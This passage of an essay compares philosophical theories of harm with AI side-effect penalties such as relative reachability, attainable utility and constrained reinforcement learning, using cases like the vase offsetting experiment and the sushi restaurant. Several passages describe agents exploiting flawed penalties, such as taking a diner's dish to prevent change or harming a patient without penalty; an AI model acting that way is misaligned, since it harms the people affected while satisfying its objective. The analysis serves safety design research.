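| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

The third row shows the harm. The last row for treatment 2 covers allergic patients whom the drug kills before the disease can. These are cases of preemption, and this form of the formula counts them as zero harm.

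A clinical trial would show only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either drug. The 0.1 figure also assumes that robustness and allergy are independent. With the same survival rates, treatment 2 would harm nobody if only patients too weak to survive the disease were allergic, and its expected harm would be 0.2 if only robust patients were. An agent that measures harm this way therefore needs a causal model of how each patient would respond, because survival rates alone don't determine the expected harm.

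### Options instead of well-being

A penalty with an inaction baseline starts from the same comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability also resembles the formula for harm, since both subtract the actual value from the baseline value and ignore gains.

If survival is all that matters, this shared comparison is enough to give the same ranking. Suppose there are only two states, alive and dead, and a penalty can use the full causal model of each patient. The relative reachability penalty would be 1/2 for each robust patient killed by treatment 2 and zero for everyone else, so treatment 2 would rank as worse, as it does under the harm formula.

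The match disappears when well-being and the agent's options don't rise and fall together. Suppose a patient can be well, in pain or dead, and the agent can cause or relieve the pain but can't reverse death. If the agent does nothing, the patient stays well. If it causes the pain and never relieves it, she is much worse off than she would have been, which is a serious harm on the counterfactual comparative account. But the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero, because the agent can still reach all three states. If the agent kills her, it can no longer reach two of the three states, so the penalty is 2/3. The penalty would be the same if she were already in pain and would otherwise have stayed in pain for the rest of a miserable life, although her death might then be a benefit on the counterfactual comparative account.

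Putting the patient's well-being into the penalty would not fix this, because the penalty would measure how well off the agent could still make her, whereas harm depends on how well off she will actually be. Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability and attainable utility as members of one family of penalties. Each penalty is a weighted sum of differences V(s′) − V(s) between the baseline state and the actual state, taken over a list of "sources of value", which are states for relative reachability and reward functions for attainable utility. If the patient's well-being were the only item on the list, the penalty would look almost exactly like the formula for harm. But V is the best that the agent could achieve from a given state, so an agent with painkillers in its cupboard could leave her in agony and incur little or no penalty.

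### Single acts and whole courses of conduct

In the offsetting experiment, the agent that put the rescued vase back on the belt left the vase's owner no worse off than if the agent had never acted. On the counterfactual comparative account, the agent's conduct as a whole did not harm her. But putting the vase back did harm her, because she would still have a vase if the agent had skipped that step. The two verdicts are consistent because the whole course of conduct and its last step are different events, and the account compares each with a different alternative.

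The inaction baseline corresponds to the verdict on the whole course, and the stepwise inaction baseline to the verdict on the last step. The stepwise baseline doesn't match the account exactly, because they differ on lifting the vase. On the account, lifting it did the owner no good, since it broke in the end. A stepwise penalty with inaction rollouts compares lifting the vase and then doing nothing with doing nothing at all. The vase survives only if it is lifted, so the penalty counts the lifting as a successful rescue, whatever the agent does next.

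An owner who had seen her vase standing safely on a table would object if an agent then broke it, and "it would have broken anyway" would be a poor defence. This is a reason to judge acts one at a time. But the agent that opened a door and let in the wind had a reason to close it only when the penalty covered its conduct as a whole. If each act is judged separately, the agent's fault was failing to close the door, and the counterfactual comparative account has particular difficulty with failures to act.

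### The golf clubs

In one of Bradley's examples, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harms him. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit people is not harming them. If it were, most of us would be harming most other people most of the time, because there is nearly always something more we could give them. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

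Hanna replies that the account applies to events, and that not doing something, such as Batman never giving Robin the Batmobile, isn't obviously an event. Even if Batman considered giving it to him and decided against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which he never thought of it, so Robin would still not have it.

The golf clubs are different because Batman had intended to give them to Robin, and Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin by changing his mind. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, and does this only by changing Batman's mind. If the Joker's meddling harms Robin because of its effect on him, then Batman's change of mind, which has the same effect, must harm him too. Hanna thinks the harm is small, and adds that anyone who finds it too trivial to count could require harms to be of a minimum size.

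Klocksiem tries to avoid this conclusion with a similar case in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Klocksiem thinks Archie was never likely to give the hat away, so Jughead would probably have gone without it anyway. Hanna agrees if Archie is simply selfish. But if Archie changed his mind because a fashion critic mocked the hat, he might well have given it to Jughead had the critic not influenced him.

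De Villiers-Botha attacks the claim that omissions are not events. Suppose Batman has $100 in his pocket and never thinks of giving it to Robin. On Hanna's view, he does not harm Robin, but a slightly kinder Batman who considers giving him the money and decides not to may harm him. Likewise, a Batman who walks past a drowning Robin without thinking to help does not harm him. The reply therefore favours people who never think of others. Hanna could answer that such a person is blameworthy without having caused harm, which is plausible for the drowning. But it is harder to accept that whether Robin is harmed should depend on whether Batman thought of helping him.

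### Choosing a default

Richens and colleagues deal with omissions by not fixing the default action in advance. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob golf clubs, the default is that she keeps them, so keeping them causes zero harm. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over. Her failure to do so then causes a harm of 1, if Bob's having the clubs counts as 1 and his not having them counts as 0.

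Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead. On their definition, an act harms someone only if she ends up below the default and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, because American waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, so the default includes a tip. The same customer would not harm a waiter in a European country where waiters don't expect tips.

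*Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives a numerical example in which Alice is tipping a waiter and has only $5 in cash. The customary tip is 20%, so the default is 0.2, and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter. The harm is the default or the best outcome Alice could have produced, whichever is lower, minus what the waiter gets. Leaving $5 causes no harm, and leaving $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If Alice had $30 to spare, the default would be lower than her best outcome, and a $1 tip would cause a harm of 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19.

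Richens and colleagues use their two treatments again to show how much the harm depends on the default. The patient has died in each case below, and the harm figures follow from the probabilities given earlier.

| What happened | Default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor who should have given treatment 1 gave nothing | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |
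| A doctor followed the guidelines and gave treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.5 |

The negligent doctor and the bystander both fail to treat the patient, and she dies of the same disease in either case. The default differs because only the doctor has a duty to treat her. The solution to the omission problem therefore relies on a moral judgement, which the measure was supposed to avoid. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is assessing the harm, just as a researcher has to choose a control group before measuring the effect of a drug.

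The last row is a reply to an objection from Beckers and colleagues, who imagine a patient who has a rare allergic reaction to a properly prescribed drug. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so caused no harm, which is plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the correct action, so one can compare the drug with no treatment and find the harm.

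They also give a counterexample to defining harm by a default level of well-being. Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs instead of giving him one, and Eve robs him. Eve clearly harms Bob, so the default must be higher than his well-being after the robbery. But Alice could also have kept him from falling below that level, so the definition implies that she harmed him too. Using a default action instead avoids this result, because Alice's default can be to keep her clubs.

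The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that harm is always relative to a chosen alternative, so strictly speaking no act harms anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. If Norcross is right, no baseline a designer could choose is the correct one for identifying harm, although some may still be more useful than others.

### Doing nothing on a winding road

A designer who uses the no-op as the baseline for a penalty has chosen one default for every situation. This default gives a sensible result for the golf clubs, since an agent that keeps its own property incurs no penalty. But it works badly if Bob has already paid for the clubs, because a robot clerk could keep his money and do nothing without incurring a penalty.

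The winding road that Krakovna and colleagues describe is a worse problem, because the no-op there leads to a crash, so the agent can spill coffee without penalty. If the coffee is scalding and lands on a passenger, the harm formula with the no-op as the default action even counts the burn as a benefit to her, because a burn is better than a crash. Any other injury less serious than the crash would also count as a benefit.

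The philosophers' version of the account avoids this problem by comparing the spill with the closest world in which it does not happen. In that world the car stays on the road and the coffee stays in the cup. The passenger would have been better off there, so the spill harms her. The no-op comparison fails because it removes the steering along with the spill. This difference rarely matters in a gridworld, where the agent makes one move at a time, but it matters for a driver, who does several things at once.

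Philosophers face a similar difficulty. Daniel Immerman proposed the Worse than Nothing Account, which judges harm by comparison with doing nothing to the person. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this account faces fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better default for the car, and the agent would then incur a penalty for the spill. They add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. A designer would have to specify what careful behavior looks like separately for driving, shopkeeping and nursing.

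### Do people have reason to avoid harm?

People are supposed to have reason to avoid harm, and Carlson argues that this doesn't hold on the counterfactual comparative account. In his main example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting the very thin ring around it wins $1,200, but you aren't skilful enough to hit the ring on purpose. Hitting board 2 wins $100. Suppose that if you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and that if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything. The account then implies that hitting board 1 would harm you and hitting board 2 would benefit you, even though you have no reason to choose board 2.

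One repair compares an action only with what the agent would have done intentionally instead. Carlson brings the problem back by adding a board that pays $2,000, which you would have hit instead of board 1, and a board that pays nothing, which you would have hit instead of board 2. A second repair compares each action with the best one available. This gives the right answer about the darts, but it makes the omission problem worse, because Batman could nearly always have done more for Robin.

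The second repair also doesn't help with events that nobody chooses. Carlson imagines a machine that tosses one of two coins. With the first coin you win $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails, and with the second you lose $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If a coin that lands tails would otherwise have landed heads, tails on the first coin harms you and tails on the second benefits you, even though anyone would prefer winning $1,000 to losing it.

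In *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*, Feit (2022) answers a closely related argument by appealing to plural harm, which is harm that several events do together. Feit has also suggested, in defence, that harm plays a smaller part in moral reasoning than philosophers assume. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) rejects this defence.

A more direct reply is to use the same default for every option. Compared with not throwing, hitting board 1 gains $1,000 and hitting board 2 gains $100, so the better throw no longer counts as the harmful one. Carlson tentatively argues that making harm relative to a contrast isn't much help, and the choice of contrast still needs a justification. But a fixed default prevents this reversal. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same advantage, because at any moment it compares all the agent's possible actions with the same no-op.

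### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

In *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, Pitcovski and Peet (2022) describe Ruth, a driver who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to turn. If she turned right, she would very probably find treasure. If she turned left, a cruel gang would very probably kidnap and enslave her. She dies before reaching the junction. No single world counts as the closest one in which she lives, so her death may be anything from a serious harm to a considerable benefit. They think a defender of the account can reasonably accept this.

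They are more troubled by chance in physics. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny probability that a dropped ball will stay in the air, or that a fluctuation will damage the pain centre of someone's brain and leave her in agony for life. When a healthy person dies at 20, she has a good life in almost all the closest worlds where she survives, but in a few she suffers this agony. The account requires her to be better off in all of them, so it is never definitely true that her death harmed her. The same goes for almost every other event.

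Pitcovski and Peet argue against the natural reply, which is to ignore freak possibilities and ask what happens in most of the closest worlds. They say it fails when the actual world is the freak one. Suppose a woman swallows poison that, by an extraordinary chance, cures her illness. Swallowing it benefited her, because she would otherwise have stayed ill. But if she had refused it, refusing would also have benefited her, because it would then have been true that swallowing the poison would have killed her.

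Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that the trouble extends to most standard cases of harm. In these cases, he says, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been. For example, if Smith hadn't broken Jones's knees, Jones would probably have walked home safely, but he might have stepped in front of a bus. This objection is more serious than the golf clubs example, which shows at most that the account gets some special cases wrong.

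The most promising answer is to replace "would" with probabilities, as Richens and colleagues do. Their formula weights each alternative outcome by its probability, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of lifelong agony makes almost no difference. But their model assumes that each patient has fixed traits, such as an allergy, that determine how she would respond to each treatment. The probabilities describe what the doctor doesn't know, so there is still a fact about what would have happened. If the world is really chancy, there may be no such fact, and Smith can only have deprived Jones of a very good chance of getting home unhurt. That is a serious loss, so the ordinary verdict still holds, but harm now consists in having worse prospects than one would have had.

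Discovering that physics is deterministic after all would not be enough either. Pitcovski and Peet point out that an indeterministic world would still be possible, and a theory of harm should not imply that a genocide there isn't definitely harmful to its victims. They conclude that rejecting the account seems the best option, but they offer no replacement, because they know of no other account that can explain harms of deprivation such as death.

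## Is harm being worse off than before?

Jones could walk before Smith swung the bat, and afterwards he couldn't. On the temporal account, his broken knees are a harm because they left him worse off than before. It doesn't matter whether he might otherwise have stepped in front of a bus, because the account compares his condition with his own past, not with what would have happened. The account also implies that Batman did Robin no harm by changing his mind about the golf clubs, since Robin had no clubs before or afterwards.

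Philosophers also call this the historical account. Zhou, in *What it means to suffer harm*, calls it "the most unpopular account" but defends it. Zhou defines suffering harm as entering a state in which one is worse off than before. Rabenberg argues that "worse off" should mean worse off in some respect. On this reading, a drug that cures a patient's paralysed left hand but paralyses her right little finger both helps and harms her.

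### Perry, Velleman and Thomson

Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, claims only that a worsening is necessary for harm. Something must cause one of the person's relevant interests to fall below its earlier level. Perry was answering Joel Feinberg, who had imagined a model whose captor keeps her from entering the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thought that she was no worse off than before her detention, and that the harm must therefore lie in her having less than she would have had.

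Perry replies that she did lose something she already had, the option of entering. He reaches the same conclusion if someone innocently sends her to Atlantic City in a year when the pageant is in Houston. He is less sure that an organiser harms her by cancelling the whole event for financial reasons, although she loses the same option.

This reply makes the account more flexible but could make it too broad. Robin had good prospects of owning golf clubs until Batman changed his mind. If a person can lose a prospect, Batman may have harmed him after all. Perry could answer that the model lost the option of doing something, whereas Robin was only waiting for a gift.

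In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman (2008) uses a theory of self-concern to arrive at the comparison with the past. People care in a special way about their future selves, who will remember their present hopes and see them fulfilled or disappointed. Velleman has no such link to the man he would now be if he had become a freelance writer in 1978 instead of returning to graduate school. He can envy that man, but he shouldn't regard the man's good fortune as his own loss.

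Suppose a thief empties Velleman's bank account. Velleman thinks the thief harmed his past self by depriving that self of a comfortable future, though this is again the loss of a prospect. He concludes that his resentment should fade as that past self recedes, even though the gap between his actual wealth and what he would have had keeps growing.

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of the temporal account in 1990 but rejected it in 2011 for a revised counterfactual account. On her later view, as Rabenberg describes it, something harms a person if it causes her to be in one state and thereby prevents her from being in a better one. In her example, a villain throws acid in a man's eyes, and a bystander applies a neutraliser in time to leave him with dim vision instead of none. Both caused the dim vision, but only the villain also prevented good vision, so only the villain harmed him.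 Rabenberg points out that this verdict still relies on history, because the villain "prevented" good vision only in the sense that the man had it and then lost it.

### Adding a cause

The temporal account determines whether a person has suffered harm by comparing her condition with how she was before. It needs a further condition to identify who or what harmed her, because a worsening can follow an act without resulting from it. Zhou's later paper, *What it means for an event to harm*, adds a causal condition, so that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before.

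Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causes rather than a theory of causation, but does assume that simple counterfactual theories are false. On those theories, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If they were true, an event would harm someone on Zhou's account only if she was both worse off than before and worse off than she would have been without the event.

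Perry rejects that combined test. Its supporters might call a worsening that would have happened anyway "protoharm" and reserve "harm" for cases that pass both tests. Perry answers that people ordinarily call protoharm "harm". Whether the person responsible should pay compensation is a separate question, and what would have happened anyway may well affect the answer.

### A decline, a birth and a recovery

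Critics of the temporal account usually start with cases about patients. In one of Unruh's cases, a doctor gives a terminally ill patient who is deteriorating fast a drug that relieves her suffering and slightly slows the decline. She is worse off after taking the drug than before, so the account seems to imply that the doctor harmed her. Unruh replies that the account implies only that the patient suffers harm, which is true, and leaves open whether the doctor caused it.

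Zhou's causal condition gives a direct answer, since the disease caused the decline and the drug limited it. Suppose the patient's well-being falls from 10 to 7, and would have fallen to 4 without the drug. But the drug is then one cause of her being at exactly 7, much as the neutraliser was one cause of the dim vision. A defender of the condition has to explain why causing her to be at 7 doesn't amount to causing her to be below 10. Most people can easily make this distinction by common sense, but a programmer would need a rule for it.

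The account is harder to apply to a child who never had what she lacks. Perry imagines that someone does something to a woman's body that later prevents the fetus she conceives from developing two arms. This seems to be a harm, yet the child was never better off. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that a fetus has a natural potential to develop two arms and that interfering with this potential itself makes the fetus worse off. He calls this "slippery ground", because one could describe almost any missed benefit as interference with some potential. His answer therefore depends on counting only potentials that belong to the nature of the being affected.

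The temporal account implies that a patient born with a painful condition is not harmed by it, because she was never better off. Unruh finds this implausible and concludes that the account is not enough by itself. On her hybrid account, a person suffers harm if her well-being is lower than it was before, or if she is in a bad state. Velleman accepts the implication. He measures all harms and benefits from what a person has at birth, so nothing that anyone did before then can have harmed her. His view is consistent, but it faces a serious objection, since it implies that someone who knowingly caused a child's disability before birth did the child no harm.

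The account also has trouble with acts that stop someone from recovering without making her condition worse. In Rabenberg's example, Bob has a cold and will recover today unless someone warms the room by a few degrees. Someone does, and the germs survive for another day. Bob's cold never gets worse, yet the person who warmed the room seems to have harmed him.

On Unruh's approach, Bob suffers harm because he is worse off than he was before he caught the cold, and the harm is more severe because it lasts longer. As an illustration, she multiplies the loss by its duration, so a drop from 100 to 50 for ten years has a severity of 500, though she admits that this method is too simple. Her answer also compares Bob's condition with how he was before the illness, rather than just before the room was warmed. It explains why Bob suffers harm, but not what makes warming the room an act of harming.

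Thomson suggested another defense of the account, that a fall in a person's chances could itself be a worsening. Bob had a good chance of recovering today and now has none. Rabenberg objects that every prevented benefit would then be a harm. He adds that people want good chances only for what they may bring, so the chances are not themselves part of well-being. He also argues that someone who is as well off as possible has no chance of improving. If such a chance were part of well-being, she would lack part of it and so could not be as well off as possible.

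### The starting state as the past

Like the temporal account, a penalty with a starting-state baseline compares the present with the past and ignores what would have happened anyway. It also depends on duration in much the way Unruh suggests, because the agent incurs the penalty again at every step while the difference lasts.

This comparison explains why the agent in the sushi restaurant takes the dish before the diner can eat it. The dish was whole at the start, so once the diner eats it, a relative reachability penalty counts every state with a whole dish as lost. In the gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues built, the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish, so even a very small penalty makes interfering the higher-scoring choice.

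The temporal account doesn't support this behaviour. The diner was hungry before his meal and is better off after it, and the sushi has no well-being to lose. If anyone is harmed, it is the diner, who loses the option of eating his food when the agent takes it, just as the model lost the option of entering the pageant. An agent that minimises change from the starting state can therefore harm someone by preventing a change that would have benefited him.

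Zhou's account also compares a person's condition with her condition before a particular event, whereas the starting-state baseline stays fixed at the moment when the agent began work. Rabenberg describes a magician who replaces a torn-off arm. If the magician supplied a perfect arm and later made it mediocre, he would first benefit the patient and then harm her. But even a mediocre arm is better than no arm, so comparing her health with its starting level would show no loss. The longer an agent works with the same people, and the more it helps them, the more harm such a comparison could miss.

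### Would a causal condition cure the penalty?

The starting-state baseline penalises changes no matter who causes them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also expected interference from a method by Shah and colleagues, which treats the starting state as evidence of what people want. Tong and colleagues rejected the baseline for the same reason. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that work on side effects now often uses a world in which the agent takes no action as the baseline.

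A designer could instead keep the starting state and add a causal condition like Zhou's, so that the penalty covers only losses that the agent caused. The simplest test of causation is whether the loss would have happened without the agent. Applied to relative reachability, this test changes the amount that each state x contributes to

max(min(R(s₀; x), R(s′; x)) − R(s; x), 0)

where s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state that would have followed if the agent had never acted, and s is the actual state. A state now counts as lost only if the agent could have reached it at the start and could still have reached it after doing nothing. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the whole dish no longer counts, and the agent has no reason to take it. If the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole, the loss still counts.

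This repair amounts to the combined test that Perry rejected. If the agent destroys something that another cause would have destroyed anyway, the formula assigns no penalty. The temporal account is attractive partly because it counts such losses as harms.

A better repair would use a different test of causation. Perry favours the legal scholar Richard Wright's test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the effect. The diner's bite passes this test for the disappearance of the sushi, but the agent's walk across the room does not. The agent would therefore incur no penalty for the eaten sushi, but it would incur one for breaking a vase moments before someone else could.

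To apply this test, the agent would need a model of how each change came about, because it can't tell what caused a difference just by comparing two states. Richens and colleagues assume a causal model of this general kind, but use it to compare the outcome with that of a default action rather than with the past. With a good enough model, a causal condition would probably prevent the interference. The penalty would still count a broken vase that nobody wanted, because knowing what caused a loss doesn't show that the loss made anyone worse off.

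### Losing a good, or never getting it

Matthew Hanser's event-based account also treats harm as loss. Hanser says that to suffer harm is to undergo an event in which one loses a basic good, such as sight or intelligence, or is prevented from gaining one. Rabenberg explains that these goods are roughly those that make many different parts of a reasonably happy life possible. On most other theories, to harm someone is to put her in a harmed state.

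This account handles the patients well. The child with a missing arm and Bob with his cold both suffer harm because something prevents them from gaining a basic good. The doctor who slows a decline prevents a further loss. Hanser can also count death as a harm. This is difficult on a temporal account because, if the dead have no level of well-being, a dead person isn't worse off than before. In a later reply, Unruh reports that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg also raised an objection from death against her hybrid account, and she defends the account. Hanser holds that the dead have no well-being but that dying consists in losing "vital powers". Rabenberg objects that a person can lose something only if she can exist without it, and nobody can exist without vital powers.

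The other half of Hanser's account, which covers prevented gains, seems to classify too many things as harms. In one of Rabenberg's cases, you are dying and have a paralysed little finger. One pill would leave you paraplegic but let you move the finger without effort. A second would cure you completely, except that moving the finger would always hurt slightly. Taking the second pill prevents you from gaining a painless finger, so Hanser's account implies that taking it harms you, which Rabenberg thinks is plainly wrong.

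Rabenberg proposes the narrower rule that preventing a benefit harms someone if it leaves her poorly off in the same respect. Warming the room harms Bob because he stays ill. But if Bob were healthy, and the heat stopped a pill from turning him into a bodybuilder, it wouldn't harm his health. This rule needs a standard for being poorly off, which a comparison with the past cannot provide. Lee's *In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming* makes a related objection to Hanser. Lee argues that an event counts as suffering harm only because it leads to a harmed state, so the event-based account is at best a version of the state-based account it was meant to replace.

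Hanser's theory is the closest of these to a penalty on lost options. His basic goods are useful for many kinds of life, and attainable utility rests on the similar idea that some conditions are useful for many goals. The two kinds of harm also correspond to two baselines. Comparing the outcome with the starting state can detect the loss of something that was already there, while comparing it with the result of inaction can also detect a gain that the agent prevented.

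But Hanser's account concerns what a person loses, whereas relative reachability measures what the agent can bring about. A robot that irreparably damages its own arm may lose access to many states and incur a large penalty, although no person has lost a basic good. If the robot locks the model in her room and keeps the key, she loses her freedom of movement, but the undiscounted penalty is zero as long as the robot could restore everything by unlocking the door. A penalty closer to Hanser's account would have to measure what each person can still do, so its designer would need to specify who those people are and which goods matter to them.

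## Is harm being in a bad state, whatever the alternative?

To explain why warming Bob's room harmed him, Rabenberg needed a standard for being poorly off. The non-comparative account uses only such a standard. If a cold is a bad state, anyone who causes Bob to have one harms him, whether or not he was healthy yesterday and whatever would otherwise have happened to him.

### Harman's list and Shiffrin's gulf

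Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, holds that an act harms someone if it causes her pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She regards these states as bad in themselves, not because a better one was available. She adds that there is a strong moral reason against any harmful act, and that a larger benefit to the same person isn't enough by itself to justify it. She designed the account mainly for acts that create the people who suffer from them, such as conceiving a child who is bound to be ill.

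Shiffrin defines harm as a condition that clashes substantially with a person's will, or is so foreign to it that there is a severe gulf between the two. She wanted to explain why preventing harm seems to matter more than providing an equally large benefit. If harm and benefit were distances below and above a baseline, losing ten units of well-being and gaining ten would differ only in direction, and the difference in importance would need a separate explanation. On her view, harm is a distinct kind of condition, and its importance is connected with that of autonomy.

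### The broken arm

Suppose a rescuer can save an unconscious, drowning woman only by breaking her arm. On the counterfactual comparative account, he does not harm her overall, because she would otherwise have died. Harman and Shiffrin would say he does harm her, but permissibly, because he prevents a greater harm. Shiffrin makes a similar point about a surgeon who amputates a patient's leg to save her from something worse. The patient may have no complaint against the surgeon, but the loss of her leg is still a strong reason to relieve her pain and give her a prosthetic.

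Now suppose that the woman is healthy and asleep, and that breaking her arm would bring her a great advantage. She would again be better off on balance, yet Shiffrin thinks that breaking her arm surgically would be unjustifiable without her consent. Even a patient who was glad of the result could fairly demand compensation, whereas someone rescued from a greater harm could not. Harman and Shiffrin can explain this difference, because only the drowning woman was facing a greater harm. Consent alone can't explain it, since neither woman consented, and a comparison of overall well-being can't either, since both end up better off.

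Matthew Hanser objected to Harman with a case in which a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving one of them means breaking his arm. Hanser argued that the benefit of staying alive justifies the injury. Harman replied that by a "benefit" she means a positive good, such as a pleasant experience, and that saving a life prevents a harm instead. Her reply depends on death being a harm in its own right. If death were bad only because it deprives people of good experiences, it would be hard to explain how saving a life differs in kind from providing those experiences.

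### Death and the standard of health

Death is hard to count as a bad state, since a dead person may not be in any state at all. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, avoids this problem by including events. She proposes that an act harms someone if it puts them in a state, or makes them undergo an event, that is worse than living in bodily health. Health here means what is normal for the species, which excludes cuts, burns, diseases and deformities. It also includes a normal lifespan, so an early death falls short of it.

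The account therefore still makes a comparison, but with a fixed standard instead of the person's past or the alternatives. Harman leaves the boundaries of health vague, but says that the cases she cares about, such as children burned by acid rain, are clearly below the standard. Painlessly killing a healthy woman of 100 is also a harm on Harman's later list, which includes death at any age. The standard of health does not explain why, because the killing does not deprive her of a normal lifespan.

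Shiffrin objects that many harms do not affect anyone's health, and that Harman's standard probably does not explain what is harmful about rape. The obvious explanation on her own account is that rape violates the victim's will.

But relying on the will causes other problems. Rabenberg doubts that mice have wills, though he is sure people can harm them. Shiffrin says she is looking for a core notion of harm to individuals, and that damage to a plant or an insect is harm only in an extended sense. Rabenberg answers that killing and maiming are central examples of harm, whatever the victim. He also imagines breaking someone's arm while she is unconscious and then fully restoring it. A defender of Shiffrin could reply that the victim would have objected if she could have. But this doesn't cover masochists, who want their injuries, or a man so depressed that he has no wishes.

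Rabenberg's last example is a child whose mother orders her to stop playing in the mud. The order clashes with the child's will but doesn't seem to harm her. Rabenberg finds it forced to say that the mother justifiably harms her to prevent something worse.

### The lottery winner

A broader account avoids these objections. Rabenberg suggests listing the components of well-being, such as health, friendship and intelligence, and setting a threshold of acceptability for each. Someone is in a bad state if she falls below any of them, and the thresholds could vary from person to person. Separate thresholds are better than one for life as a whole because, as Shiffrin points out, a single threshold might not count a billionaire's broken leg as a harm, since his life would still be going well enough.

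But no threshold of this kind can detect a loss that leaves someone well off. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who loses half of the jackpot to a thief. The winner is not in a bad state, yet the thief seems to have harmed them. Rabenberg makes the same objection with a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence.

Shiffrin accepts the consequence, saying that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars has lost a benefit but has not suffered a harm. Unruh objects that people who lose well-being can generally claim compensation, while people who merely miss a benefit generally can't. If the genius's loss is not a harm, the genius's claim to compensation needs some other basis. Harman can reply more easily because her definition gives only a sufficient condition. She says that causing a bad state is harming, but she doesn't rule out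 other kinds of harm, and she leaves open whether depriving people of what they are entitled to belongs in the same category. This protects her definition from the counterexample, but it also prevents the definition from showing that an act is harmless.

### Unruh's hybrid account

Unruh's hybrid account counts both ill-being (a life going badly in some way) and a loss of well-being as harm, so it covers the genius and the lottery winner as well as the patient born in pain. Unruh argues that the two are related because in both cases something has adversely affected the person's actual welfare, whereas someone who misses a benefit is only worse off than she might have been.

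The account therefore treats people who lose a jackpot differently from people who never win it. In one of Unruh's cases, Ann prevents Bob from buying a ticket that would have won. Unruh says that Bob suffers no harm, although Ann's interference may still be objectionable. Unruh supports this with a variant in which Ann persuades Bob to put the ticket money into his pension instead. Bob misses the same jackpot, but nobody would be tempted to say that Ann harmed him.

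The two halves of the account can conflict. When a fairy's potion eases Cinderella's toothache without curing it, Cinderella is in a harmed state because her tooth still hurts, and in a benefited state because it hurts less. Unruh accepts both verdicts and warns against adding them together. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Subtracting Ann's loss of 10 from her remaining 5 gives −5, the same as Bob's score, although Ann's life is going well and Bob's is going badly.

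The warning matters for measuring degrees of harm. A bad state can be measured by its depth and duration, and a loss by its size and duration, but Unruh offers no way to combine the two into one total. A penalty has to be a single number. A designer who followed her account would have to decide how to weigh pain against lost advantages, or set separate limits for each.

### Does "causes" bring the comparison back?

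Richens and colleagues argue that the non-comparative account only hides the counterfactual comparison, because the formal methods for deciding what caused an outcome rely on counterfactuals. They are right that an agent could not apply Harman's definition without a causal model. But whether the woman's arm would have broken without the rescuer is a different question from whether her life would have gone better without him. He broke her arm without making her worse off. Harman also treats the counterfactual test for causation as sufficient but not necessary, since a second cause might have produced the same injury if the first had not.

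Comparing well-being does matter again when someone improves a bad state. Suppose an operation gives a nearly blind patient blurred vision. Blurred vision is a bad state, so the surgeon who caused it seems to have harmed her. For Harman, whether he has depends on how the operation works. If a laser cures the original problem but damages the nerves, the surgeon has caused a new impairment and has harmed the patient, though justifiably. If he scrapes away part of a film covering the retina, he has caused her to have blurred vision but has not caused her to be visually impaired, so he need not have harmed her.

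Rabenberg thinks this distinction fails in the case of a magician who replaces a torn-off arm with a mediocre one. The new arm aches, and the ache is a new bad state, so Harman would have to say that the magician harms the patient.

Harman's distinction also seems to excuse an angry man who hits someone with a bottle and makes the victim's poor eyesight worse. The victim was already visually impaired, so the attacker didn't cause him to be. Harman therefore suggests that causing someone to be in a bad state "rather than in a better state" is also sufficient for harm. The attacker meets this condition because he caused blurred vision rather than mild impairment, but the surgeon doesn't, because the alternative to blurred vision was near-blindness.

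This gives the right verdicts, but only by comparing two levels of well-being, and it leaves open which comparison to make. In both of Harman's cases, the person's earlier state is also the state she would have stayed in. Suppose instead that a patient's sight is failing, and a drug halts the decline halfway. Her vision is now blurred, which is worse than it was before but better than the blindness she would have had without the drug. Deciding whether the drug harmed her requires choosing between the temporal and counterfactual comparisons that the non-comparative account was supposed to replace.

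### Constraints and thresholds

The AI objectives closest to the non-comparative account are those in which the designer marks certain states as bad in advance. A fixed constraint forbids the agent to do something, such as injure a person. A safe region is a set of permitted states that the agent must not leave, such as room temperatures between 15 and 30 degrees. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a cost c for bad states as well as a reward r, and the agent has to

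maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ L

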